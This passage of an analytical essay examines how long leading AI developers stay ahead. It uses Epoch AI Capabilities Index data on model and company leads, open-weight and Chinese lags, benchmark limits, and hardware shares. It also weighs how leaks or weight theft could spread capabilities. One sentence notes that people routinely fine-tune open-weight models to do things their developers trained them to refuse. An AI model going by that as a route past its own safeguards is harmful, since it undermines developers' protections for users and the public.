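| Publication | Methods | Continues only if the leader allows it |
| Staff movement | Methods and practical experience | Mostly stops |
| Training on outputs | An imitation of the model | Continues while the leader sells access |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Continues, and the thief may also get the leader's researchers |
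| Open-weight release | The finished model | Continues only if the developer allows it |

Automating AI research would make a successful theft much more damaging. A manufacturer who smuggled a spinning mule out of Britain did not also get the engineers who could design a better one. Someone who stole an AI system that could do AI research would get both the leader's technology and the ability to improve it. The system might know the leader's unpublished methods, and the thief could run as many copies as its hardware allowed. Copies loyal to the leader might refuse to work for a thief, but people routinely train open-weight models to do things their developers taught them to refuse. So even if leaks became rarer, they could transfer more knowledge in total.

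The leader could reduce the risk of imitation by no longer selling access to its best model and selling only what the model makes, as Shulman suggested for emulations. But selling less would leave it with less money for hardware, as Christiano pointed out.

### Measured leads

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index because the best models usually reach the top of any single benchmark within one to three years. The index gives a rough measure of leads over a longer period. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the top place between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

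Companies stayed ahead for longer than their models did, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model with a better one. According to the dates and scores in Epoch AI's table, the lead moved from one company to another only eight to ten times. OpenAI held it from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with four models in succession. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for about three weeks, before OpenAI regained the lead and kept it until at least June 2026. A slightly earlier edition of the scores would give Google another two weeks, in February and March 2026. The median of seven weeks therefore mostly measures how often companies release better models.

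A model could rank first with only a small lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026 with a score of 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later. The confidence interval for each score is more than ten points wide, so either model could be the better one. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and says that some periods at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

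Developers of open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. A stricter test, which requires the open-weight model to score higher, gives a lag of six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November.

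The gaps between countries are even longer. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The table converts each of these leads into doublings of the leader's economy.

| Lead | Length | Doublings if the economy doubles every 15 years | Doublings if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
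| Median time at the top for one model | 7 weeks | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Open-weight lag | 4 months | 0.02 | 4 |
| Open-weight lag, stricter test | 6 months | 0.03 | 6 |
| Average Chinese lag | 7 months | 0.04 | 7 |
| GPT-4's time at the top | 352 days | 0.06 | 12 |

Four doublings would make an economy 16 times as large. But if lags shorten as growth speeds up, the last column overstates how much followers would lose.

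The open-weight lag has not shortened so far. It averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. If followers were speeding up as much as the leaders, the lag should have fallen as AI took over more of the research. This is evidence against Hanson's assumption that lead times shrink with doubling times, but it is weak because the change is small, the later period covers only five months, and export controls on chips may have slowed the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models.

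### What a benchmark lead leaves out

Benchmarks may overstate or understate a lead. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. It also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which are harder to prepare for. The true lag of open-weight models is therefore probably longer than four months.

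The index also includes only models with enough public results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as an unreleased system with no score. If every developer held back its newest model for three months, public scores would still show the gaps between them about right. But if only the leader did so, its true lead would be three months longer than the scores suggest. A company whose internal AI was speeding up its research could pull ahead for some time without the rankings showing it.

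A gap in scores is also a poor guide to the gap in economic output. The open-weight models of early 2026 were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Customers might pay far more for the better model if it could finish jobs that the other could not, or hardly any more if both were good enough. Sales also depend on price, reputation and contracts with large customers.

The scores leave out how many copies of its AI each project can run, perhaps their most important omission for a contest between projects. Two companies with equally capable models would have equal scores even if one had ten times as much hardware. By Shulman's equation, the company with more hardware would improve its AI ten times as fast once copies did the research.

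Hardware is much harder to copy than a model. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in an Epoch AI dataset, and China had about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, so those shares are uncertain. Companies had 80% of the performance in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019.

Those companies often don't build the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google sells computing to Anthropic while competing with it. The developer of the best model may therefore depend on a competitor for the machines that run copies of it. An owner of many data centres could gain more from a stolen or open-weight model than the team that trained it could.

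Much depends on how hardware is distributed. Suppose, as a rough example, that one project has 20% of the world's AI hardware and ten rivals have 8% each, and the leader's model leaks to all of them. By Shulman's equation, the leader still improves its AI 2.5 times as fast as any rival working alone. If the rivals share their discoveries with each other but not with the leader, their AI improves four times as fast as the leader's.
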